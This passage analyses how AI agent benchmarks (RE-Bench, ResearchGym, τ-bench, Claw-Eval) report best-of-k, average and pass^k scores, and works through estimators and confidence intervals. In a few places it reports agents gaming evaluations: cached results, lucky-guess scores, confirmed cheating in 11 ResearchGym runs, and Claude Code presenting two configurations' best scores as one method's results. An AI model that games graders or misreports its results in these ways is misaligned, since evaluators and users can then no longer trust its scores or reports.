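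The same caution applies when developers choose between whole agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let one agent rewrite another's code 99 times and graded each version on private data. The rewriting can change, among other things, the rule the agent uses to pick its final solution. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, but it is the highest of up to 100 noisy grades, and Srikanth and colleagues accept that it can't show improvement beyond the tasks used for selection. They therefore tested two of the improved agents on four outside benchmarks, and both beat the original on all four. However, on 22 MLE-bench competitions, the version from step 85, which had the highest grade, did worse than the one from step 47.

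## RE-Bench: the best of several runs within a fixed time budget

In Toledo and colleagues' MLE-bench experiments, submitting three solutions instead of one recovered much of the loss, but someone still had to pick the best of the three. RE-Bench also counts the best of several attempts, but each attempt is a whole run. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses RE-Bench to compare agents with human experts at research engineering. An agent can split a fixed number of hours into many short runs, and only the best one counts.

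### Seven environments, 61 experts

RE-Bench consists of seven environments, each a machine-learning task with a working solution to improve. In Optimize LLM Foundry, for example, the agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. METR scales the scores so that the starting solution gets 0 and a reference solution gets 1. An expert spent much more than eight hours writing each reference solution, and a solution that beats it scores above 1. Because these two points are fixed, an agent's score, unlike its area in MLGym, doesn't change when another agent joins the comparison.

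The human results come from 71 eight-hour runs by 61 experts. METR recruited the experts from its staff's contacts, job applicants and graduate students. According to METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), they worked in nearly the same environment as the agents and were allowed to use language models. METR asked them to reach a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight. Their average score after eight hours was 0.64.

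Agents can run commands to check their current score, list their earlier scores and submit their solution. METR's report doesn't specify whether a person's or an agent's run counts at its last score or at the best score in its log. The benchmark measures best submission@k in the first case and best attempt@k in the second. The difference is probably small for an agent in AIDE, the harness METR used for the DeepSeek models, because AIDE keeps every candidate and picks the highest-scoring one. It could be larger for a person who edits a single copy of the solution and breaks it in the last hour.

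### How splitting the budget changes the ranking

For a budget of one hour, METR gave DeepSeek-R1 two half-hour runs at each task and took the better result. A two-hour budget allowed four runs, a four-hour budget allowed eight, and so on.

In an invented example, an agent's half-hour run scores 0.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, and running it for longer doesn't improve the score. An expert scores 0.20 after two hours and, with equal probability, either 0.40 or 0.80 after eight. The expert score for 32 hours is the best of four experts' eight-hour scores.

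| Total budget | Agent, one long run | Agent, best of half-hour runs | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.10 | 0.295 (4 runs) | 0.20 |
| 8 hours | 0.10 | 0.486 (16 runs) | 0.60 |
| 32 hours | 0.10 | 0.500 (64 runs) | 0.775 |

With one long run, the agent trails the expert at every time budget. Splitting two hours into four half-hour runs puts the agent ahead, because there is a 59% chance that at least one run is good. By eight hours, the agent has nearly reached the best result that half-hour runs can produce, while the expert has been building on earlier work.

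In the results that Wijk and colleagues published with the benchmark in 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. These results are now out of date, but they show why a comparison of agents with people needs to state the time budget. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, reports that taking the best of several runs greatly improved the agents' standing, though not to the level of the top experts.

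The human scores beyond eight hours are also maxima. METR used the better of two experts' runs to represent 16 hours and the best of four to represent 32, but warns that this may not show what people could do with more time. A person with 32 hours could continue from the eighth hour instead of starting again, which would probably raise the score. But the best of four experts benefits from differences in skill between people, while the best of several runs by one agent benefits only from variation between those runs.

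The evaluator also chooses how long each run lasts. METR chose half an hour for the DeepSeek models after a little experimentation, but gave o1 two-hour runs when the budget allowed. A way of dividing the time budget that suits one agent may hold back another, so the best-of-k score depends on both the agent and the evaluator's choice of k.

### Scores since 2024

The DeepSeek models did poorly. In METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 performed at the 24th percentile of experts when given eight hours per task. DeepSeek-R1 reached the 28th percentile with 16 hours, about the same as o1 with one hour.

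Later models score far higher. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, gives an average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode and 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, so both beat the reference solutions on average. In the older model's evaluation, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), each agent has 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour runs, and the best run counts on every task but one. The report covers five of the seven environments because the other two need internet access.

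The model's 1.27 and the experts' 0.64 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the model is twice as good. The 0.64 is the average of single eight-hour runs, while the 1.27, assuming the method stayed the same, is mostly the best of 16 runs over 32 hours. With only five tasks, one task can also change the average substantially. The increase from 1.04 to 1.27 is a total of 1.15 points across the five tasks, and most of that could come from a large gain on one. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, discounted a weak RE-Bench result for OpenAI's o3 for the same reason.

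In Optimize LLM Foundry, the score also depends heavily on the scale used. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the reference solution. Google DeepMind describes this as double the reference score, which matches the ratio of the two running times. The result would be (300 − 47) / (300 − 94) = 1.23 on a scale linear in seconds, and 1.60 on a logarithmic scale.

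Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles pass/fail results for single runs from METR's published run logs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 97% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62%, GPT-5 in 38% and Gemini 3 Pro in 35%. An agent that succeeds in 35% of runs on every task would succeed at least once in 16 runs 99.9% of the time, so an average best-of-16 score above the reference is consistent with failure in most single runs. The harness and the set of tasks probably differed from Google DeepMind's.

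### Estimating the best of k from n runs

An evaluator who has exactly k runs can report the highest score, but another set of k runs would give another maximum. With n runs, where n is at least k, a better estimate is the average maximum over every possible choice of k runs. There is no need to list the choices. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, x₁ to xₙ, and give the i-th smallest the weight

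C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The i-th score is the maximum of a chosen group when the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 scores below it, which can happen in C(i − 1, k − 1) ways. Dividing by the total number of groups, C(n, k), gives the share of groups in which it wins.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole experiment it averages out to the true expected maximum of k runs. The proof requires the runs to be independent and the agent to stay the same. Every group of k runs is then a fair sample, and averaging over groups keeps the estimate unbiased.

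The four submissions from the example at the start scored 0.50, 0.55, 0.74 and 0.78. For k = 2 there are C(4, 2) = 6 pairs:

| Submission | Pairs in which it is the higher | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.092 |
| 0.74 | 2 | 2/6 | 0.247 |
| 0.78 | 3 | 3/6 | 0.390 |

The contributions add up to 0.728 after rounding, compared with a mean of 0.6425 for a single run. If submissions are scored as pass or fail, the same formula gives the usual estimate of pass@k, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of passes. At a threshold of 0.70, two of the four submissions pass, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

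*ProofOptimizer* (2025), a paper on shortening mathematical proofs, derives the same weights and notes that they also give the expected worst of k runs. The method is to reverse the sign of every score, apply the formula and reverse the sign of the result. For the four submissions, the expected worst of two is 0.557. Anyone who has a benchmark's individual scores can therefore calculate both the expected best and the expected worst without new runs.

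### When k is close to n, or larger

The highest score always has weight k/n. With four runs, that is half of the total weight for k = 2 and all of it for k = 4. If the best submission had scored 0.90 instead of 0.78, the estimate would rise by 0.03 for k = 1, by 0.06 for k = 2 and by 0.12 for k = 4. An unbiased estimate can therefore be poor, because it can depend almost entirely on one lucky or unlucky run.

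*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect for searches over a model's training settings. It compared the unbiased estimate with one that draws the k scores with replacement, so the same run can appear more than once. The second estimate is too low on average (0.707 instead of 0.728 for the four submissions with k = 2), but it varied less in the paper's simulations, and the difference in variance grew as k approached n.

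Dodge and colleagues then took 100 real training runs for each of two text classifiers, one better than the other, and repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 runs of each. With k equal to the number drawn, the unbiased estimate put the worse classifier ahead more often than the estimate with replacement did, so they recommend the latter. For an agent benchmark, it is more useful to collect many more runs than k, because the choice of estimate then hardly matters. With all 100 runs, the two estimates looked much the same.

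Google DeepMind drew samples of 16 from 24 runs and took the maximum of each. If the samples were drawn with replacement, as is usual, the best run appears in 49% of them and at least one of the best three in 88%. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for a task is then the highest score among the 24 runs. The interval can't include any higher score the agent might have reached in another 24 runs, so it understates the uncertainty at the top.

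Sometimes k is larger than n. METR reports five runs of DeepSeek-V3 per task, but a 16-hour budget corresponds to 32 half-hour runs. Walder and Karkhanis show that no unbiased estimate exists in such a case. When runs either pass or fail, with probability p of passing, this is because the average of any estimate based on n runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while the true value, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, has degree k.

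METR doesn't explain how it filled the gap. If it drew 32 scores with replacement from the five, the sample would include the best of the five 99.9% of the time, so the "16-hour" result would in effect be the best of two and a half hours of work. This could badly underestimate an agent that rarely succeeds. If 5% of runs succeed, all five runs will fail 77% of the time, although 32 real runs would include a success 81% of the time.

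### What the user receives

Best-of-k describes what a user gets only if the user can tell which run is best. This is simple in Optimize LLM Foundry, where a user who wants a faster script can start 16 runs, check that each result still works, time them and keep the fastest. On such a task, variation between runs reflects real differences in what they produce, and the maximum is the score of a result the user can keep.

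In one RE-Bench environment, the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent doesn't see its score, so neither it nor a user in its position could pick the best of 16 results. METR dropped the task from its DeepSeek evaluations because models often did well by choosing lucky numbers, which gave best-of-k an unfair advantage. Google DeepMind kept the task but used the mean of the runs. Google DeepMind's approach seems better because it keeps a task where judgment without feedback matters and credits the agent with the result a user would get on average.

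In many real cases, the user chooses between submissions better than at random but not perfectly. Suppose the user runs the agent twice and recognizes the better submission with probability q. The expected result is q × 0.728 + (1 − q) × 0.557. At q = 0.5, the user is guessing and gets the mean, 0.6425. At q = 0.75, the result is 0.685, which is half of the possible gain over guessing. Development cases recovered about the same share in *OWE-Bench*. Reporting the maximum, as some benchmarks do, is equivalent to setting q = 1, which gives 0.728.

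The score used to choose the best run must also be accurate, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate true performance, and it must be hard to cheat. A run that exploits the scorer would be chosen as the best, so METR checked some runs by hand for forbidden functions and cached results.

The user also pays for all k runs, including the ones they discard. For the four submissions, the second run adds 0.086 to the expected best, the third 0.042 and the fourth 0.010, each at the same price. The user can't tell from a best-of-4 score alone whether the fourth run's gain is worth its price.

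RE-Bench counts the hours spent on repeated runs, which is better than ignoring them, but an hour of one model may cost far more than an hour of another. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary mode on cybersecurity tasks once Google DeepMind accounted for the cost of running the model. The card's RE-Bench score of 1.27 comes from Deep Think mode and is not adjusted for this cost.

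### Does best-of-k flatter agents?

An obvious objection is that an agent given 16 runs in eight hours will look better than it is, while the expert gets only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper on selective reporting in model rankings, proves that the best of several independent scores is higher on average than a single score whenever the scores vary.

The advantage is also larger for erratic agents than for steady ones, and training a model for its best result over several tries can make it more erratic. When Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2, a model from 2024, for the best of eight answers to mathematics problems, it solved 42.6% within eight tries, compared with 37.1% after ordinary training. On a single try, it solved 20.7% instead of 22.2%.

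The reply is that repetition is a real advantage of software. With enough machines, an evaluator can run 32 copies of an agent at once and get 16 hours of work in half an hour. Getting the same from people would mean finding 32 experts. People are also free to start again during their eight hours, but they usually do better by continuing. A company that wants the fastest training script for a given budget has no reason to keep the agent from using its best strategy.

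This reply is convincing for tasks such as Optimize LLM Foundry, where the user can measure the result and the budget covers every run. It doesn't apply to someone who runs the agent only once or can't check the results.

The score also depends partly on the evaluator's decision to split the budget. METR found that DeepSeek-R1 was bad at recovering from its own mistakes and would probably have done better by starting over. Splitting the budget forces the agent to start over every half hour, which limits the time it can lose to a run that has gone wrong. In a single eight-hour run, the agent would have to notice that it was stuck, save its best version and start over without being made to.

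## ResearchGym: the best of three runs against their average

RE-Bench's best-of-k scores don't show what a typical run achieves. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark from February 2026, reports both the best and the average of three runs. It also counts how many runs improved on the methods they started from, and the agent looks much weaker by that count than by its best scores.

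### Five papers with the main idea removed

Garikaparthi and colleagues started from 1,387 papers that major machine-learning conferences had singled out in 2025. They cut the list to 90 with GPT-5 and some simple filters, then chose five by hand. From each paper's code they removed the new method and kept the datasets, the scoring scripts and the older methods. The agent has to invent a method that beats the baseline, which is the strongest of the older methods. As a check, they put each removed method back and got close to its published scores.

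The agent has to improve one of the following:

- **Continual learning:** teaching an image classifier new classes in stages without making it forget the earlier ones.
- **Materials tokenization:** splitting scientific text into pieces that keep the names of substances intact.
- **Cross-modal retrieval:** matching pictures with captions when the queries differ from the training data.
- **Time-series explanation:** finding which points in a sensor recording led a classifier to its prediction.
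- **Replay buffers:** choosing which past experiences a reinforcement learning program should train on again.

The tasks contain 39 sub-tasks in total, most of which apply the same method to another dataset. Each task has one primary sub-task, and the main scores refer to it.

GPT-5 ran three times on each task in a harness called RG-Agent, with a limit of 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It could search the web, except for 160 blocked addresses connected with the five papers, and could run the grading script at any time. Garikaparthi and colleagues then continued the best run on each task for another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. Progress had usually stopped after about nine hours.

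### Average, best and baseline

Each score is the agent's result divided by the published result of the withheld method, so 1 means the agent matched the paper. The baseline column is calculated here in the same way from the published task scores.

| Task | Average of three runs | BEST@3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Materials tokenization | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
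| Cross-modal retrieval | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Time-series explanation | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Replay buffers | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

BEST@3 appears to be a best submission@3, because it excludes at least one higher score from the middle of a run. On average it is nearly twice the mean score, a difference Garikaparthi and colleagues call a "capability-reliability gap". But only one of the 15 runs beat the baseline, by 11.5%. The agent produced valid results on an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks, and on the primary sub-task in 12 of the 15 runs.

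The agent's 0.94 for continual learning is lower than the score it would have received by leaving the best older method unchanged. That method labels 86.75% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 88.01% for the paper's withheld method and 80.42% for the agent's best run. The older method already reaches 99% of the published score, so the paper's whole improvement lies between 0.99 and 1. The 0.94 may be slightly high, since the scores printed for this run give about 0.92. Across the five tasks, the unchanged older methods would average 0.95, compared with the agent's 0.76.

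RE-Bench avoids this problem by giving the starting solution a score of 0 and the reference solution 1. On that scale, the agent's best accuracy in continual learning would be −5.0. But the scale works badly when the two solutions' raw results are close together. In time-series explanation, they differ by only 0.015 on one of the two metrics, where the agent's best run would score 9.4. Garikaparthi and colleagues say they excluded some papers that improved on the baseline by only a point or two, but the gains in continual learning and materials tokenization are no larger than that. For such tasks, it is probably best to print the baseline next to the normalized score.

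### The run that passed the published result

The successful run was in time-series explanation. The metric removes the points that a method ranks as most important and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes. One version replaces the removed points with average values, and the other replaces them with zeros.

| | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Withheld method | 0.463 | 0.602 |
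| Agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |

The agent beat the withheld method by 27% and the baseline by 31% on the first version, but fell short of them by 13% and 8% on the second. The 1.07 ratio to the withheld method and the 11.5% gain over the baseline are averages across the two versions. The result is still a real achievement, because the lead on the first version is far larger than the variation between parts of the data. But the run completed only one of the task's seven sub-tasks, so it doesn't show that the agent's method is better in general.

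The method explains why the classifier preferred its chosen class to the runner-up, not just why it found the chosen class likely. Garikaparthi and colleagues found similar ideas in papers from late 2025, but the agent made no web searches in this run and the papers appeared after its training data ended. They credit the success to controlled changes and steady iteration, though the scores they print rose much less steadily. The first attempt, after nearly five hours, scored 0.231 with average values. Later attempts scored as low as 0.054, and at 8 hours 10 minutes the score was 0.126. The next score listed is the final one, 0.589, at 9 hours 21 minutes. If the run had ended an hour earlier, it would probably have counted as another failure.

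The same list shows how a best attempt can combine scores from different solutions. An attempt at 5 hours 55 minutes scored 0.590 with zeros, higher than the final solution, but only 0.103 with average values. Taking the maximum of each column would credit the agent with about 0.59 on both, which no single solution achieved. Claude Code made this kind of mistake in its own report on cross-modal retrieval. One configuration scored 79.0% on picture-to-text search and the other scored 79.3% on text-to-picture search, but each scored 0.1% in the opposite direction. The agent reported the two high scores as one method's results, and the researchers rejected them.

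### Failures to find and failures to deliver

Garikaparthi and colleagues describe seven recurring failures in the logs but don't count how often each occurred. Most of them keep an agent from reaching a good solution. The agent settles on one idea early and tunes its settings when it should reconsider the idea itself. In more than 20 runs at continual learning, including extra experiments, every method the agent proposed was a variation on one recipe. It also changes several things at once, so it can't tell what helped, and starts compute-heavy training before checking that the code works. In one replay-buffer run, the agent predicted that "returns should improve substantially" while they stayed near zero.

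Even when the agent was given a better idea, carrying it out was a serious obstacle. In a separate set of single runs, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the withheld method. It generally understood the idea but scored below the baseline on every task, often because of programming errors. With replay buffers, for instance, it wrote a generator for artificial training data that never produced any.

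Other failures happened after the agent had something worth delivering. Materials tokenization requires results on two datasets. According to the run-by-run accounts, every run scored fairly close to the baseline on one dataset, but none finished both. One run had its result after 80 minutes, moved on to other sub-tasks and never improved it. In cross-modal retrieval, one run beat the baseline on ordinary photographs, then tested the search in the wrong direction on pictures of people, so its results there didn't count. In one of the runs with a hint, the agent saved complete results in a folder layout that the grading script rejected, though they were below the baseline.

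These failures help explain the gap between the average and BEST@3. The averages for materials tokenization are consistent with one run receiving a score and two counting as zero. If every run had received credit for the dataset it finished, the average would be about 0.48 instead of 0.17, almost equal to BEST@3. In cross-modal retrieval, the text-to-picture scores are consistent with two runs at about the baseline and one at zero. The two tasks account for 36% of the total gap. In continual learning, by contrast, the two weaker runs completed the primary sub-task but never scored above about a fifth of the baseline, so they had no good result to deliver.

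For several runs, the published data don't show which kind of failure occurred. One time-series run scored 0.704 with average values after five hours, far above the withheld method, and ended at 0.357. It may have lost an excellent solution, or it may have lost nothing, because the earlier score may have covered only some of the five parts of the data that the final score covers. A replay-buffer run reached 2,915 with one random seed, but the task requires an average over three seeds, and the best final result was 1,407. The higher score seems more likely to have come from a lucky seed than from a solution the run later lost.

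The agent averaged 8.4 attempts per run at the primary sub-task, but the paper lists individual attempts' scores only for the successful run, and only for 11 of that run's 13 attempts. The submission had the best combined score of those 11, so the within-run loss was zero unless one of the two missing attempts scored higher. The loss in the other 14 runs is unknown, but Garikaparthi and colleagues have released the logs, so other researchers could calculate it if they first check which scores came from complete evaluations.

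### What one success in 15 runs supports

One success in 15 is a rate of 6.7%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 32%. The data therefore fit both an agent that almost never beats the baseline and one that beats it nearly a third of the time. The interval assumes that all runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. Because the tasks clearly differ in difficulty, it is only a rough guide to the average rate on these five tasks, and it is weak evidence about research in general.

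Three runs give only a very rough estimate of an agent's success rate on a single task. If one of the three succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 91%. On the four tasks where no run succeeded, it runs from 0% to 71%. If an agent beats the baseline in one run out of ten on average, there is a 73% chance that all three runs will fail to do so, and it would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

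The successful run is better evidence of what the agent can reach than of how often it gets there. If the score is sound, GPT-5 in this harness can reach at least 1.07 on the primary time-series sub-task, however many other runs fail. The best observed scores on the other tasks are also only lower bounds, so the agent may be able to beat those baselines, but the results show that a user shouldn't expect it to in a single run.

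The BEST@3 scores are uncertain because each rests on a single run out of three. The paper prints a standard deviation of 0.0 next to them, which can't describe how much BEST@3 would vary if somebody repeated all three runs. If we count a run as a pass when it beats the baseline, the agent passed one of five tasks at least once, but passed no task three times out of three, which is what pass^3 measures.

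Cheating can also inflate the best score. An automated inspector flagged 11 of 25 runs in a harness listed as "BasicAgent", probably another name for RG-Agent, and a manual review confirmed cheating in all 11. The 25 include unfinished runs, and the paper doesn't identify which of them, if any, are among the 15 in the main results. Garikaparthi and colleagues say they fixed one source of cheating, access to files from earlier runs, before the final runs.

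### Other agents and later benchmarks

Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 one run per task, with limits of 24 hours and $20. Codex averaged 0.62 and Claude Code 0.24, with missing results counted as zero. Codex's score should be compared with GPT-5's average of 0.39, not its BEST@3 of 0.76, although Codex had twice the time and money. Neither agent beat a baseline, but both came close in continual learning, where Claude Code scored 0.985 and the baseline 0.988. The paper concludes that both agents show a similar gap between capability and reliability. With only one run per task, the best and average scores are the same, so these results can't show such a gap.

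Newer models have since replaced all of these. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) warns that an older model's score is weak evidence about a newer one. Its example is the best MLE-bench score, which rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026.

*FrontierCS 2* (2026), published in October, applies the same design to 48 tasks from 13 areas of computer science. Its agents must beat the code that the benchmark's developers deleted, which is like requiring a score above 1 in ResearchGym. On 32 of the tasks, at least one run by one of its 12 agents passed. This result takes the best run from many agents, so it can't be compared with GPT-5's one task in five. *FrontierCS 2* also hides its final tests and shows the agent only a development score, whereas an agent in ResearchGym can choose its solution by the same score that later counts.

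Three runs per task remain common. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tests seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 36 research tasks with three runs each, 756 in total. Because it has more tasks than ResearchGym, its overall average for each model is much more reliable, but it still has only three runs from which to estimate the best a model can do on any one task.

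## τ-bench: success on every run instead of at least one

In ResearchGym, one success in 15 runs was useful evidence of what GPT-5 could reach. An airline that lets an agent change customers' bookings needs to know how consistently the agent succeeds, because each customer gets the result of a single conversation. The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for this kind of work. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task.

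### One request, one correct outcome

In each task, the agent talks with a simulated customer, played by a second language model with instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database, and it can take at most 30 actions. The original version has 115 tasks about an online shop and 50 about an airline.

In one of the shop tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows a return or an exchange on a delivered order, but not both. The customer's instructions are to ask how much each option would save and choose the one that saves more. The run succeeds only if the agent returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database and mentions both savings, $54.04 and $41.64; otherwise it scores zero.

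Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that only one final state of the database is correct, which lets a program grade each run without a human judge. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked those with low success rates for mistakes. The program still passes some runs that break the policy, such as one where the agent returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm.

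Pass@k requires only one success, which suits programming because tests can pick out a correct solution among several. A customer-service agent has one chance with each customer, so Yao and colleagues asked how often it would handle the same request correctly every time. The request and the database stay the same between runs, but the conversation changes. They ran the agents at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation probably starts with the customer's wording.

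In the original results, which are now dated, GPT-4o did best of the 12 models, succeeding in 61.2% of shop runs and 35.2% of airline runs. Its pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports later results on the 50 airline tasks, including 54.0% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 scored 30.0%, lower than GPT-4o in 2024, probably more because of the different harness than a loss of ability. These scores come from one evaluation per model, so pass^k can't be estimated from them for any k above 1, and each has a standard error of six or seven points.

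*MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has to use tools, as in technical support. *CAST* (August 2026) still reports pass^k on τ-bench. It also uses τ-trait, an extension with 218 tasks and simulated customers with different personalities.

### From c successes to pass^k

Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n runs at a task. The estimate of pass@k given earlier, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. The estimate of pass^k is the share that contain only successes:

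pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If six of eight runs succeed and k = 4, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four runs contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Only two runs failed, so every group contains at least one success and pass@4 is 1. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) defines pass^k more simply as (c/n)^k. For example, an agent with a 70% success rate on a task has a pass@3 of about 97% but a pass^3 of only 34.3%. This is correct if 70% is the agent's true success rate. When c/n is only an estimate, Milletarì and Kundu show that the simple formula gives too high a result on average, because overestimates of the success rate raise the result more than equally large underestimates lower it. An agent with a 50% success rate has a true pass^4 of 0.0625. With four runs,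 the simple formula averages 0.166, while the formula with combinations averages the true value.

Both formulas also require n to be a number of independent runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of coding agents that instead set n to the number of unit tests in one submission. An agent whose code passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one whose code passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, though each ran once and failed. In the paper's simulated data, this mistake raises the average score from 0.04 to 0.97. The paper calls the corrected measure "reliability@k", but it is still the probability of at least one success.

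### Two agents that succeed half the time

A mean success rate doesn't determine pass@k or pass^k. The following two agents both succeed in half of their runs:

| Agent | Success rate by task | Mean | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Erratic | 50% on every task | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The erratic agent has a 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 chance of failing all four runs and the same chance of succeeding on all four. The steady agent's results don't change when the runs are repeated.

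Which agent is better depends on the work. A company could have human staff handle the requests that the steady agent always fails and leave the rest to the agent. If tests can identify a correct result, as they often can in programming, the erratic agent is more useful, because it would solve 94% of the tasks at least once in four runs.

Someone who knew only the mean and raised it to the fourth power would get 0.06 for both agents, which is wrong for the steady one. The powers therefore have to be taken for each task first and then averaged. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper from April that models agents' runs as Markov chains (sequences of random steps between states), proves the general rule. If p is the success rate, which varies, and μ is its mean, then

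pass^k = mean of p^k ≥ μ^k,

pass@k = 1 − mean of (1 − p)^k ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^k.

For k of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if p doesn't vary. When p varies, using the overall mean makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high.

The difference can be large. GPT-4o's mean in the shop was 61.2%, which is 2% when raised to the eighth power, but its published pass^8 was more than ten times as high. Its failures must have been concentrated in some tasks, and it must have solved others nearly every time.

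Pass^k can't be higher than the mean success rate, because succeeding k times is never more likely than succeeding once. An agent with a mean of 72% could have a pass^5 anywhere from 19% to 72%, so if a benchmark publishes only the mean, readers can infer little about the agent's consistency.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends using the gap between pass^k and μ^k to detect runs that aren't independent, for example because they share cached data. But on a whole benchmark, differences in difficulty between tasks are enough to produce a large gap. To detect dependence between runs, an evaluator would have to repeat the same task in several separate batches.

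If the next four customers bring four different requests, drawn at random, the chance that all four get the right result is the overall mean to the fourth power, μ⁴, or about 6% for both agents. Pass^4 is the chance that four customers with the same request all get the right result. Pass^k therefore doesn't measure how often an operator will get through a whole day without an error.

### Claw-Eval: from graded scores to successes

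A τ-bench run either succeeds or fails, but many tasks allow partial success. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 300 tasks first published in April, grades each run from 0 to 1. The score is

safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness).

Completion is the weighted share of the task's requirements that the agent met. Robustness is the share of failing tools that the agent later got to work, or 1 if none failed. Safety becomes 0 if the agent takes a forbidden action, such as emailing someone the task never authorized.

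A run passes if it scores at least 0.75. With three runs per task, a task counts toward pass@3 if its best run passes and toward pass^3 if its worst run passes.

In the main experiments, an agent could reach the 0.75 pass threshold on a safe run by completing about 69% of the task. Ye and colleagues didn't make any tools fail on purpose, so robustness was 1 and every safe run got 0.2 points for it.

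Claude Opus 4.6 led the 14 models in the main comparison, with an overall pass^3 of 70.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score but a pass^3 of 67.8%. A revised version of the paper also includes newer models on the 161 general tasks, most of which involve office services such as email and calendars. Here they are next to their predecessors, in percent:

| Model | Average score | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap |
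|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.6 | 91.3 | 75.2 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 60.2 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4 | 84.3 | 62.9 | 21.4 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 73.8 | 73.9 | 57.1 | 16.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 65.8 | 17.4 |

All three newer models improved on both pass@3 and pass^3, but pass@3 rose more, especially for the Claude and GPT models. They can now solve many more tasks in at least one of three runs, but only a few more in all three.

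The choice of threshold affects the ranking. Ye and colleagues recalculated pass^3 with other thresholds and compared each ranking with the one at 0.75, using Kendall's correlation. This is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, and each disagreement lowers it. The 14 models form 91 pairs, so the correlations can be converted into the approximate number of pairs that change places:

| Threshold | Kendall correlation | Reversed pairs |
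|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.65 | 0.87 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 12 |

Ye and colleagues call the ranking stable near 0.75, which is fair for thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80. A user who needs 90% would see about one pair in eight switch order. Changing the weight of completion has a similar effect because it also changes how much of the task an agent must complete to pass. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.8, the agent must complete 75% of the task, as it must with a threshold of 0.80 in the original formula. The correlation is 0.93 in both cases.

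Ye and colleagues also made tools fail at random, up to 60% of the time, by returning an error or responding slowly. Pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 70.8% to 56.5%. The scoring rule may account for part of this drop, since an agent that doesn't recover every tool gets fewer points for robustness and must complete more of the task to pass.

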